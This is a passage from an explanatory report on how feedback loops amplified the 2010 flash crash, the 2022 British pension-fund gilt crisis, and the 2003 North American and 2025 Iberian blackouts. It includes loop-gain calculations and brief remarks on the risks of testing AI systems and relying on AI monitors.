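Under this rule, the program sold much faster on 6 May than it would have on the days before. On the three previous days, traders exchanged about 2.4 million E-minis in each 405-minute session, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At that volume the program would have sold about 530 a minute and needed well over two hours. On 6 May it averaged about 2,700 a minute until the pause and, according to the joint report, finished the order in about 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar number, using manual trades and programs that also took account of price and time.

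The loop does not explain all of this speed, because volume was already high before the program started. It also cannot explain the fall in prices by itself. If the program sold 35,000 contracts before the pause and finished within 20 minutes, it sold the other 40,000 afterwards, while prices were rising. The program followed the same rule throughout, but buyers returned after the pause. Their earlier withdrawal must therefore have been part of the loop. Falling prices drove buyers away, and with fewer buyers, each further sale pushed prices down more.

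### What a test of the program would have found

Suppose the mutual fund's broker had tested the selling program beforehand by replaying a recorded day of trading, which is a common method. Recorded volume does not react to new sales, so m and the gain would both have been zero, however strong the loop would be in a live market. If a more careful tester had added the program's own sales to the recorded volume, m would have been 1 and the gain 0.09, which looks harmless. The program would have passed either test, and the 9% limit would have looked like a sensible precaution, since it stops a seller from swamping a quiet market. A replay would be just as misleading for a trading agent built on a language model.

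Tests of the other programs would probably also have been reassuring. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said that its credit controls, order limits and Stop Logic "operated as designed". Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts and compared their trading on 6 May with the three days before. Second by second, these accounts tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and this pattern did not change during the crash. Someone watching for abnormal behaviour would have found none, even though the accounts sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped sharply shortly before the pause.

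The intermediaries' limits on their holdings did not change either. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Small holdings protect each firm from a sudden fall in prices, but they also meant that these intermediaries together could absorb at most about 6,000 contracts from an order of 75,000. An analyst could have compared those two figures without any model of feedback and estimated roughly when the market's capacity to absorb the selling would run out.

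The comparison is rough because other traders could hold more. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that a mixed group of "opportunistic" traders bought most of the difference. They could probably do this because many of them were arbitrageurs, who could sell shares at the same time, so they did not have to bet on a recovery. This extra capacity would disappear if arbitrage stopped working.

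### The dispute over causes

CME Group objected to the emphasis on the mutual fund's order, saying it made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the order ran. The second figure is weak support for the objection, because the program's rule would have held its share to about 9% whether the other 91% came from independent investors or from traders passing the program's contracts back and forth.

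The role of high-frequency traders is harder to settle. In an early version of their paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The published version emphasizes that the traders' behaviour did not change. Both can be true, because the same selling as prices fall does more harm when few buyers are left. Their share of volume fell from 34% on the previous days to 29% on 6 May, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded more than usual.

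In a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen instead blame the breakdown of arbitrage between markets. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market to buyers in all the others. When they stop, the seller can sell only to local buyers. Yueshen adds in INSEAD Knowledge that prices for the same shares drifted apart across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash. This order fits their explanation, although an existing shortage of buyers might have caused both the price gaps and the crash. They call their evidence suggestive.

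Their argument also complicates the regulators' account, in which arbitrageurs spread the fall from E-minis to shares. Arbitrage probably gave the seller more buyers by spreading the selling pressure to shares while it worked, then left the E-mini market to absorb the rest alone once it broke down.

Another explanation is market manipulation. In April 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from London, with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges covered *spoofing*, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. Large fake sell orders make other traders expect prices to fall. Sarao had placed orders for thousands of E-minis just before the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. But he used the same methods on many days when no crash followed, and according to the American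 authorities he switched off his main spoofing program at about 2:40, five minutes before the low. He may have made the market more fragile, but he seems unlikely to have been the main cause.

Fake orders would matter more if traders already found it hard to see what others were doing. IESE's *Market liquidity* (2026) presents an argument by the economists Giovanni Cespa and Xavier Vives that a market loses its ability to absorb orders when traders cannot see how much others are buying or selling. A trader who sees a price fall then cannot tell whether one fund is selling for its own reasons or everyone else knows something the trader doesn't, so the safe choice is to stay out.

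Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner at the time, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and the evidence supports him. The same mutual fund company had sold as many contracts before without a crash, so the size of the order alone cannot explain this one. On 6 May, traders were nervous and few were buying, and the rule tied the speed of the selling to the turmoil that the selling was helping to create.

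### Attempts to measure the loop

Filimonov and Sornette, who estimated how much of the movement in E-mini prices was a reaction to earlier movement, also applied their method to the crash. Their measure of loop gain is the *branching ratio*, the average number of further price changes that each price change directly sets off. On 6 May it rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95, which raised the amplification factor from about 3.6 to 20.

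They compared this with 27 April 2010, when a credit rating agency downgraded Greece and prices fell by a similar amount in similarly heavy trading. The ratio hardly moved that day. The method therefore seems able to distinguish a fall caused by news from one that feeds on itself, although two episodes are a weak test.

Filimonov and Sornette also suggest that the ratio could provide a warning, because at about 2:30 it was already above its 95th percentile. If the timing is right, the market had become unusually reactive before the mutual fund sold anything. However, this threshold would give frequent false alarms. They measured the ratio every five minutes, or about 80 times in a trading day, so around four readings a day would exceed the 95th percentile even in normal times.

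Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, challenged the finding that feedback had increased since 1998. They fitted the model to two months of trading at a time, whereas Filimonov and Sornette had used at most 30 minutes, and they allowed the influence of each price change to fade much more slowly. With this approach, the ratio was close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. They suspected that reactions had simply become faster, so that more of them fell inside a 30-minute window. They simulated markets with a ratio of exactly 1 and reactions that sped up over the years, and the earlier method gave a ratio below 1 that rose steadily, much like the original result. They reserved judgement on whether the method could warn of flash crashes.

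Filimonov and Sornette replied that long windows also have a flaw. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), they simulated events that did not influence one another but arrived at different rates in different periods. The standard fit gave a ratio close to 1, although the true value was zero. A busy morning of trading after important news can therefore look as if the trades triggered one another.

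Each side had shown that the other's method could find a pattern that was not there. But they agree that short-term feedback increased, and that is the relevant kind for a crash that lasted 13 minutes. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) notes that researchers have debated for more than a decade whether the branching ratio in markets is close to 1. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) advises treating a fitted value of exactly 1 as a sign of a problem with the model or the data.

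Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, studied eight heavily traded American shares and found that about half of the recorded changes in their best quoted prices were side effects of combining quotes from many exchanges. When a price moves, one exchange's update can arrive a fraction of a millisecond before another's. The combined record then shows two changes instead of one, and a model fitted to that record counts the second as a reaction to the first. This error does not affect the flash crash estimates, because the E-mini trades on a single exchange, but it would affect similar estimates for most American shares.

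An estimate of 0.95 could also miss a short period when the gain was above 1, as in Sornette's simulations. The gain may therefore have been above 1 during the worst minutes of the flash crash, as assumed in the illustration with m = 15, but the published estimate is not enough to confirm this.

### Trading pauses and circuit breakers since 2010

Since a five-second pause had apparently stopped the fall, regulators introduced more pauses. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that in June 2010 the SEC worked with Finra, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, on a trial of *circuit breakers*, which automatically halt trading after a large price move. A trial of new rules for cancelling extreme trades followed in September. In 2013 exchanges began to replace the circuit-breaker trial with a system called *limit up–limit down*. It blocks trades in a share at prices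 outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, and halts trading in the share for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market from a 10% fall to 7%. The Dow's drop of about 9% in 2010 had not been enough to trigger the old rule.

An advisory panel considered making brokers set price or volume limits on programs that execute large orders (ForexLive, 2010). Such limits would weaken the loop before a halt was necessary. With a volume limit of 4.5% instead of 9%, for example, each contract sold would have to generate more than 22 contracts of volume, rather than 11, before the gain passed 1. A price limit would stop the program once the market had fallen far enough.

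The new halts were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when American share prices plunged at the opening. Exchanges halted individual securities nearly 1,300 times that day. Most of these were *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Some of the funds fell much further than the shares they held. Arbitrageurs normally close such gaps by buying the fund and selling the shares, but this is risky when either may stop trading at any moment. The halts were meant to slow falling prices, but they partly disabled a damping feedback that would have narrowed these gaps.

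A pause in one market can also disrupt another. On 7 October 2016 the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes, and the exchange in Chicago paused trading in sterling futures. Some banks' programs relied on futures prices to set their quotes. A review by central banks concluded that the pause may have led some of these programs to withdraw from the much larger currency market, which had no pause.

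The 15-minute market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020 as the coronavirus pandemic spread. It gave investors time to think, but on 16 March prices fell further after trading resumed, and the S&P 500 ended the day down 12%. In 2010 buyers returned within seconds of the pause because little had happened to make American companies worth less, whereas in March 2020 much of the economy was shutting down, and many investors still wanted to sell after 15 minutes.

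## The British pension fund crisis of September 2022

In September 2022, a government budget set off a crisis that forced British funds managing money for pension schemes to sell government bonds. Their lenders wanted cash within days, so a trading halt would not have saved the funds. AI played no part, but the feedback loop was simple enough to write as a formula, and economists have since used records of almost every trade to estimate how much of the damage the loop caused.

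### Gilts, pensions and borrowed money

The British government borrows by selling bonds called *gilts*, most of which pay fixed sums until a set date. When interest rates rise, new gilts pay more, so investors will buy old ones only at a lower price. A gilt's *yield* is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields rise when prices fall. The price change is large for gilts with many years left to run. If the yield on a 20-year gilt rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 20%.

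A *defined-benefit* pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement, and the cost of that promise depends partly on interest rates. Suppose a scheme must pay £100, plus inflation of 2% a year, in 40 years. If its savings earn 3% a year, it needs about £68 today, but if they earn 4%, it needs only about £46. Because falling rates make the promise more expensive, schemes protect themselves by owning gilts, which gain value when rates fall, an approach called *liability-driven investment* (LDI).

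Many schemes could not afford enough gilts. Cunliffe (2022), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that more than 40% of schemes had been in deficit in August 2021. The schemes also wanted shares and other assets that might grow faster. To have both, they put part of their money into LDI funds, which borrowed to buy more gilts.

A fund's *leverage* is the value of its assets divided by its *equity*, which is its assets minus its debts. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a scheme with £100 that puts £30 into an LDI fund. The fund borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts, so its leverage is 5. If gilt prices fall by 20%, the gilts are worth only the £120 the fund owes and its equity falls to zero, although the scheme still has £70 elsewhere.

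LDI funds borrowed mostly through short-term loans and pledged gilts as *collateral*, which the lender can keep if the borrower does not repay. When the collateral loses value, the lender makes a *collateral call*, a demand for more gilts or cash. A fund can meet the call from its reserves or ask its pension schemes for money. Otherwise it has to sell gilts to repay part of the loan.

At the start of September 2022, LDI funds held about £300 billion in assets, with average leverage of 1.9. Higher yields left most schemes better off, because the value of their pension promises fell by more than the value of their assets. The schemes had plenty of assets but could not turn them into cash quickly enough.

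### From the budget to the Bank's purchases

On Friday 23 September, the finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts of £45 billion without saying how the government would pay for them (Dunton, 2022). The government also raised its planned gilt sales for the year from £131.5 billion to £193.9 billion (NIESR, 2024). Long-term gilt yields rose by 0.3 percentage points that day, and LDI managers began to tell the Bank of England they were worried.

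The yield on 30-year gilts rose about another 0.5 percentage points on Monday. Managers warned that if conditions worsened, they would have to sell large quantities of long-term gilts. Taking the warnings "at face value", Cunliffe put the potential sales at £50 billion or more, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day.

On Tuesday the 30-year gilt yield fell by 0.2 percentage points in the morning and then rose by 0.67. That evening, several managers told the Bank that many funds would soon owe more than they owned and would probably start to wind up the next morning. Their lenders would then have taken the gilts held as collateral and sold those too. In three trading days the yield had risen by 1.3 points, about three times the largest earlier move over a similar period.

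Bank staff worked overnight on a plan. At 11 a.m. on Wednesday 28 September, the Bank announced that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts every working day until 14 October, or up to £65 billion in total. The 30-year yield fell by more than one percentage point that day.

Central banks usually prefer to lend in a crisis, because a loan has an end date and the borrower keeps the risk of its own investments. But these funds needed to reduce their debts, which a loan would have increased (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023, *Financial stability buy/sell tools*). The Bank bought gilts instead, but only at prices that would put off anyone who did not need to sell. By 5 October it had spent £3.7 billion and turned down most of the gilts it was offered.

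The plan excluded index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation and which LDI funds owned in large amounts. For a while, dealers bought these from the funds and sold ordinary gilts to the Bank, but by 10 October they could buy no more. The yield on 30-year index-linked gilts rose by 0.63 percentage points that day. The Bank doubled its daily limit to £10 billion and, from 11 October, bought index-linked gilts as well.

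The Bank stopped buying gilts on 14 October, as planned. It had bought £12.1 billion of ordinary gilts and £7.2 billion of index-linked ones, a total of £19.3 billion, according to a second letter from Cunliffe (2022). The prime minister also replaced Kwarteng on 14 October, and the new chancellor soon reversed many of the budget's measures. By 12 January 2023 the Bank had sold all the gilts it had bought.

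### The loop gain of a leveraged fund

Leverage determines how much a fund must sell after a fall in prices. Let the fund hold gilts worth A, with leverage L, so that its equity is A/L. If prices fall by a fraction x, the fund loses Ax. The debt stays the same, so the whole loss comes out of equity, which is now A/L − Ax. To return to its old leverage, the fund can hold only L times that amount:

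L(A/L − Ax) = A − LAx.

Its gilts are now worth A − Ax, so it must sell the difference:

(A − Ax) − (A − LAx) = (L − 1)Ax.

If prices fall by a fraction x, a fund that keeps its ratio of assets to equity (its leverage) at L must sell a fraction (L − 1)x of its original assets. With leverage of 3, for example, a 4% fall in prices forces the fund to sell 8% of its original assets.

These sales push prices down further. Suppose that when the funds sell a given fraction of their combined holdings, the price falls by λ times that fraction. The first fall, x, then causes a second fall of λ(L − 1)x, so the loop gain is

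g = λ(L − 1).

The table shows what happens after an initial 4% fall if λ is 0.2.

| Leverage L | Share of assets sold in the first round | Loop gain g | Total fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.2 | 5% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.4 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.6 | 10% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.8 | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 1.0 | No limit |

This is a linear approximation. It treats λ as constant, although each sale probably does more harm as buyers run out, and it ignores that later rounds start from smaller holdings and lower prices. It also assumes that funds can keep selling until they reach their old leverage. A fund with leverage of 5 that had sold nothing would have no equity left after prices fell 20%, and its lenders would take over the selling.

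New money from the pension schemes reduces the amount of gilts a fund has to sell. If gilt prices fall 4%, a fund that had £300 of gilts and leverage of 3 is left with £288 of gilts and £88 of equity. It can restore its leverage by selling £24 of gilts, or its schemes can pay in £8, which it uses to repay debt. The payment raises its equity to £96, a third of £288, without any sales. At leverage L, each pound of new money replaces L pounds of sales. If schemes supply half of the money needed, the loop gain halves. At leverage of 4, that would limit the total fall to 5.7% instead of 10%.

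The pension schemes had enough assets to support their LDI funds. *Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) estimates that, at the worst point, the funds' debts were at most 15–20% of the combined balance sheet of the funds and their schemes. But lenders had a claim only on the funds' own assets, and moving cash from a scheme to its fund could require the trustees' formal approval.

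The delay was worst in pooled funds, which typically served more than 20 small schemes each. In the speech *Risks from leverage*, Breeden (2022), another senior Bank official, says these schemes usually had a week or two to pay in more money. They could also choose not to pay, since they could lose only what they had already invested, and each had a reason to wait to see whether the others would pay. Pooled funds went on to sell about 13 percentage points more of their gilts than funds with a single investor.

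Breeden said the root cause was "poorly managed leverage". Pinter and colleagues put more weight on the separation between funds and schemes, and point out that life insurers that held similar assets but kept the debt on their own books had much less trouble. The two explanations are compatible, because the loop gain depends on both leverage and how much of the missing equity the schemes replace in time. The separation may be hard to remove, however. A reader of the economists' blog post replied that British rules let pension schemes borrow only for temporary needs. If so, the schemes could not simply take over the funds' debts.

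### How much of the fall came from forced sales

The budget and the forced sales both pushed gilt prices down in the same few days, so the total fall does not show how much each contributed. Pinter and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing gilts that were due for repayment at similar times and traded in the same hour. The budget should have affected such gilts about equally. But on 1 September, LDI funds owned 43% of the gilts in the group they held most heavily and only about 3% of those in the group they held least. Any extra fall in the heavily held gilts was therefore probably due to the funds' selling.

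Before the budget, the prices of comparable gilts moved together. By 27 September, the heavily held ones were 6.87% cheaper than they would have been if they had kept pace. The gap closed when the Bank stepped in, reopened to 7.77% by 11 October, and closed again by the end of the month. If the funds had sold because they had better information about what the gilts were worth, the lower prices should have lasted.

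The economists treat 6.87% as a lower bound, because forced sales of one gilt can also lower the price of another with a similar repayment date, and comparing the two leaves out the fall they share. For an upper bound, they compared all the heavily held gilts with all the lightly held ones, regardless of repayment date. The heavily held gilts fell by 23.0% and the lightly held ones by 6.3%, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. This gap overstates the effect of the sales, because LDI funds preferred long-term gilts, whose prices fall more for any given rise in yields.

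Using the lower estimate, they roughly calculated that forced sales caused at least half of the fall in long-term gilt prices. They attribute the rest to the budget, but their method cannot confirm this because it removes anything that affected similar gilts equally. The rest could also reflect other factors, such as the Bank's confirmation on 22 September that it planned to sell gilts, and rising yields abroad. Between 22 September and 17 October, by which time the government had dropped much of the budget, 30-year yields rose by 0.60 percentage points in Britain, 0.42 in Germany and 0.35 in the United States.

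If the loop gain is constant, it equals the share of the damage due to responses, so a share of one half implies a gain of about 0.5 and an amplification factor of 2. Because the Bank interrupted the loop, these figures are weak evidence of what the gain would have been on the Wednesday afternoon if funds had begun to fail.

The funds' actual sales suggest that the danger was greater than a gain of 0.5 implies. Between the budget and the Bank's announcement, they sold about £7.6 billion of gilts, or some 2.5% of their assets. If those sales lowered prices by about 7%, λ was close to 3, compared with 0.2 in the table. Some of that effect probably came from traders who had reason to expect many more sales. After a 20% fall in prices, funds with leverage of 2.4, the average just before the budget, would have to sell 28% of their assets, or £84 billion, to restore that leverage. This is about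 11 times what they had sold when the Bank stepped in. Their leverage was still rising at that point, and it peaked at about 2.8.

These are rough figures, and nobody can know how many of the remaining sales would have happened. The warnings of £50 billion came from managers who stood to benefit from a rescue. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that several people in the industry rejected the idea that many pension funds might have collapsed. They may well have been right about the pension schemes, whose finances were improving, but the Bank was mainly worried about the gilt market.

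Hedge funds could have bought more gilts than they did. They had bet about £200 billion on falling gilt prices and had made large profits. In the two weeks after the budget they bought £8.6 billion of gilts, 44% of it on the morning of 28 September, before the Bank's announcement. Anyone who bought long-term gilts that morning and sold them at the end of the day would have made about 40%. Pinter and colleagues suspect that the hedge funds were waiting for prices to reach their lowest point, though they say their evidence only hints at this. If so, the funds delayed buying because they expected a rescue, and the delay helped to make the rescue necessary.

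The damage also reached investors outside LDI. In *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, Pinter (2023) found that trading costs rose quickly for other clients, for small trades and for short-term gilts. He also found that a broader group, which included pension schemes and insurers, made net sales of more than £36 billion between 23 September and 14 October. Three firms made over 70% of the group's sales to the main dealers, so decisions by a few managers could move the whole market.

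### Why prudent decisions caused harm

Each fund that sold had good reason to, because it had to repay its lenders and keep enough equity to survive the next fall, and its own sales hardly affected the price. Suppose 100 identical funds have leverage of 4, and λ is again 0.2 for the group. After a 4% fall, one fund sells 12% of its assets, which is 0.12% of the group's holdings and lowers the price by 0.024%. A fund that tested itself alone would find a loop gain of 0.006 and conclude that a 4% fall would stay at about 4%. When all 100 funds sell, the total fall is 10%. A single fund that refused to sell would not have prevented this and would have taken larger losses.

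The lenders were prudent too, since collateral calls protect a lender if the borrower fails and so help to stop losses from spreading between institutions. But when many lenders made calls at once, their borrowers all needed cash at the same time, which strengthened the feedback loop.

Danielsson and Shin call this *endogenous risk*, the risk from shocks that arise or grow inside the system, as opposed to *exogenous risk*, which comes from outside. Danielsson's lecture slides compare endogenous risk to poker, where a player's bet changes what the others do, and exogenous risk to roulette, where a bet has no effect on where the ball lands. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) adds that traders act on the risk they perceive, and their actions then help determine the actual risk. If many of them use the same model to measure risk, its results will lead them all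 to sell at the same time. The argument would apply equally to lenders that relied on one AI model.

The Bank's own test of pension schemes before the crisis treated market moves as unaffected by what the schemes did. In 2018 its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, examined whether the pension schemes that used derivatives most heavily could meet calls after a sudden rise in rates of up to one percentage point. Other tests used the same maximum. That maximum looked cautious because the largest one-day rise in long-term yields between 2000 and the crisis was 0.29 points. But that record came from years in which LDI funds had not all needed to sell at once. Cunliffe describes the 2018 test as a check on whether schemes could pay, which is different from checking what would happen to gilt prices if they raised the money by selling.

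People had noticed the danger. In 2017 the clothing retailer Next told the Bank that higher interest rates might force LDI funds to sell assets, although its representative thought the risk was fairly low. In 2018 the committee called for closer monitoring of the funds' leverage. But there was no estimate of how large the loop could become.

### Liquidity spirals and the financial accelerator

The formula g = λ(L − 1) describes what Brunnermeier and Pedersen call a *loss spiral* in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*. Falling prices cause losses, which force investors to sell, and their selling lowers prices further. The paper also describes a *margin spiral*, in which lenders lend less against the same collateral when the market is turbulent. In October 1987, for example, the cash traders had to put up for one futures contract on American shares rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

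The formula is too optimistic because the margin spiral lowers the leverage funds are allowed. Suppose a fund has £400 of gilts and leverage of 4. After a 4% fall, it has £384 of gilts and £84 of equity, and must sell £48 of gilts to restore its leverage. If its lenders now allow leverage of only 3, it can keep just £252 of gilts and must sell £132. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that the two spirals together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and that a small loss can make buyers disappear suddenly.

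In the model, lenders ask for more collateral when they cannot tell whether a price has fallen because of bad news or a temporary shortage of buyers. If they know that the shortage will pass, they can safely ask for less, which dampens the loop. After the British budget, many investors probably could not tell the difference. The model explains the shortage of buyers in 2022 less well, because it assumes that buyers run short of money, whereas the hedge funds had just made large profits.

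A slower loop of the same kind can run through a whole economy. The economists Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist called it the *financial accelerator*. A firm with plenty of assets can borrow cheaply because its lenders face less risk. In a recession those assets lose value and lenders charge more, so the firm invests less, which deepens the recession and lowers asset values again. The Bank feared that turmoil in gilts would raise borrowing costs in the wider economy, where about £2 trillion of lending rests on the gilt market, according to Breeden. The accelerator works through borrowers who have become poorer, whereas the pension schemes had become richer. The loop started anyway because they could not get at enough of their wealth in time to meet collateral calls.

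### The reserves required afterwards

In late 2022, regulators told LDI funds to maintain the reserves they had built up by then, which were enough to withstand a rise in yields of about 3 to 4 percentage points. The Bank of England's *LDI minimum resilience* (2023) sets out the permanent minimum of about 2.5 points that the Financial Policy Committee recommended in March 2023. Of this, 1.7 points cover a five-day rise in yields of a severity expected about once in 100 years, and 0.8 points cover the ordinary risks of a fund's own assets while it waits for new money. Schemes should be able to deliver that money within five days, and funds whose schemes are slower need larger reserves. The Pensions Regulator added the recommendation to its guidance in April 2023.

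The standard also limits leverage. A 2.5-point rise in yields would cut the price of a 20-year gilt by roughly 40%, so a fund with no other reserves could survive it only if its leverage was below about 2.5. With λ at 0.2, this limit on leverage keeps the loop gain below 0.3.

Unlike the European code for AI models, which never mentions feedback, this recommendation says that funds should be able to meet collateral calls without selling assets in ways that could "trigger feedback loops". The 1.7 points still come from the historical record, which now includes September 2022. The figure therefore reflects the effect of forced sales only up to the point when the Bank stepped in, and only by the funds that were selling at the time. If another group of leveraged investors had to sell gilts alongside the LDI funds, yields could rise further. Testing this would mean asking different kinds of firms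 how they would respond to the same shock, as the Bank later did in a system-wide exercise.

In December 2023, the committee said that the new standard was working broadly as expected but that funds still had problems raising new money (Stapleton, *Bank of England's FPC says 'areas for improvement' on LDI remain*). A fund that holds the full 2.5-point buffer may still have to sell assets if its pension schemes take two weeks to send cash.

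## The North American blackout of 2003 and the Iberian blackout of 2025

Like the pension funds and their lenders, the owners of power stations and power lines protect themselves in ways that can harm everyone else. Their equipment disconnects automatically when conditions on the grid threaten to damage it, often within a second or two. In August 2003 these disconnections spread a blackout from Ohio to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In April 2025 they cut power across mainland Spain and Portugal. Cutting off some customers early enough would probably have stopped the 2003 blackout, but similar automatic cuts failed in 2025 because the feedback loop was different. AI caused neither blackout, although the 2003 blackout began with software that its users trusted too much.

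### The silent alarm at FirstEnergy

Grid operators expect equipment to fail without warning. Under the *N-1* rule, a grid must be able to lose any one line or generator without overloading the rest, and after each loss its operators have 30 minutes to prepare for the next. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the grid in northern Ohio still met this standard just before 3:05 p.m. that day and could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures.

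FirstEnergy, the company that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, relied on software that alerted its operators when a line failed or a reading passed its limit. At about 2:14 p.m. the software stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The main server failed at 2:41. Its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 3:08 and believed they had solved the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working.

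The fault did no direct damage. Most of the system went on collecting valid readings, and FirstEnergy's operators could have checked them by hand if they had known to. But they saw no alarms and assumed the grid was fine. At 2:32 a neighbouring company, American Electric Power (AEP), called about the brief shutdown of a line connecting the two companies. The operators had seen no alarm and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 3:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, and the FirstEnergy operator repeated that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. A minute later, AEP's staff decided to treat some of their own readings as a "fluke".

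The Midwest ISO, a regional coordinator, was supposed to provide a second check by simulating possible failures. One of its analysts switched off the automatic runs to fix a data error, then forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. The simulations were effectively unavailable from 12:15 to 4:04 p.m.

An assessment of the alarm software alone could have put the direct harm from this fault at zero. The fault mattered because it disabled a safeguard, the operators who could have cut demand if they had known that lines were failing. An AI monitor that alerts people only when it finds a problem has the same weakness, since its users cannot tell whether silence means that nothing is wrong or that the monitor has failed. A separate warning for failures of the alarm system would have helped, but FirstEnergy had not set one up.

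### How the load moved from line to line

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's main lines touched trees and shut down. All three were within their emergency limits, and the first was at only 44% of its limit. Investigators blamed trees that had grown too tall. But each failure shifted more electricity onto the remaining lines.

A simplified example shows why this can become a loop. Suppose five identical lines, each able to carry 100, share a load of 360 equally, so each carries 72. If one fails, the others rise to 90 and the grid survives, as the N-1 rule requires. If a second fails before anyone reduces the load, the remaining three would have to carry 120 each, which overloads them all. The tipping point lies between the first failure and the second, but the first would not look alarming.

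The figures from Ohio are similar. After the first failure, every major line was still within its normal limit. The second failure, at 3:32, pushed the Star–South Canton line from an estimated 82% of its normal limit to 120%. Nine minutes later, that line touched a tree and shut down for good. Its load moved to smaller lines, which overheated and sagged into trees and other wires. Sixteen of these smaller lines eventually failed.

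At 4:05:57 the Sammis–Star line shut down without touching anything. Lines have *relays*, which disconnect them when they detect the high current and low voltage of a short circuit. A severe overload can produce the same readings. The relay worked as designed, but it cut the last high-capacity route into northern Ohio from the southeast while demand was still high.

Until then, people could have stopped the loop. Investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service and prevented the wider blackout. That was more than a fifth of the area's demand, but only about a fortieth of the 61,800 MW that customers eventually lost. Before 3:41, cutting 1,000 MW or less would have been enough, so the longer the operators waited, the more demand they would have had to cut.

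Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy's operators up to an hour to act, but the operators might still have failed. The company had no automatic system for cutting demand, could disconnect few customers remotely, and had not used a simulator to train its operators for emergencies. Someone would also have had to decide to black out hundreds of thousands of people while they still had power.

After 4:06 there was no time for such a decision. By 4:09, the flow of power from Michigan into northern Ohio had jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW as power rerouted around the lines that were out of service. Relays disconnected another thirteen important lines in less than five minutes, again because overloads looked like short circuits. At 4:10:45 most of the northeastern United States and Ontario separated from the rest of the eastern grid, with too little generation to meet their demand. More than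 500 generating units had shut down by 4:13, most of them after the separation.

### Why losing generation raised the voltage in Spain

In the Iberian blackout, the voltage was too high and many lines were carrying too little power. Lines did not fail one after another from overload. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigated and found that power stations disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage and that each disconnection pushed the voltage higher.

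When a grid loses a power station, the shortage of generation shows up first as a fall in *frequency*, the number of times per second that the current alternates. Voltage is more like the pressure in a water pipe, and it can be too high in one region while the grid as a whole is short of power.

Voltage depends heavily on *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish power stations were absorbing it, which helped hold the voltage down. When a station disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and this pushed the voltage up.

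A long high-voltage line supplies reactive power when it is lightly loaded and absorbs it when heavily loaded. Southwestern Spain was sending large amounts of solar and wind power to other regions. When generators there shut down, the lines carried less power, which also raised the voltage.

Spanish rules strengthened the loop by requiring wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 when its output fell to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. A plant that adjusts to the voltage would absorb more as the voltage rose, which would damp the rise.

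### Ninety seconds on 28 April 2025

Power had swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes between 12:03 and 12:22 p.m. Spanish and French operators calmed these oscillations by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting some lines, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Operators had earlier disconnected some *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff had to switch the rest on by hand.

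The voltage then began to rise. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW. Demand on local grids rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off automatically, and the larger disconnections followed.

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
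| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Not separately counted |
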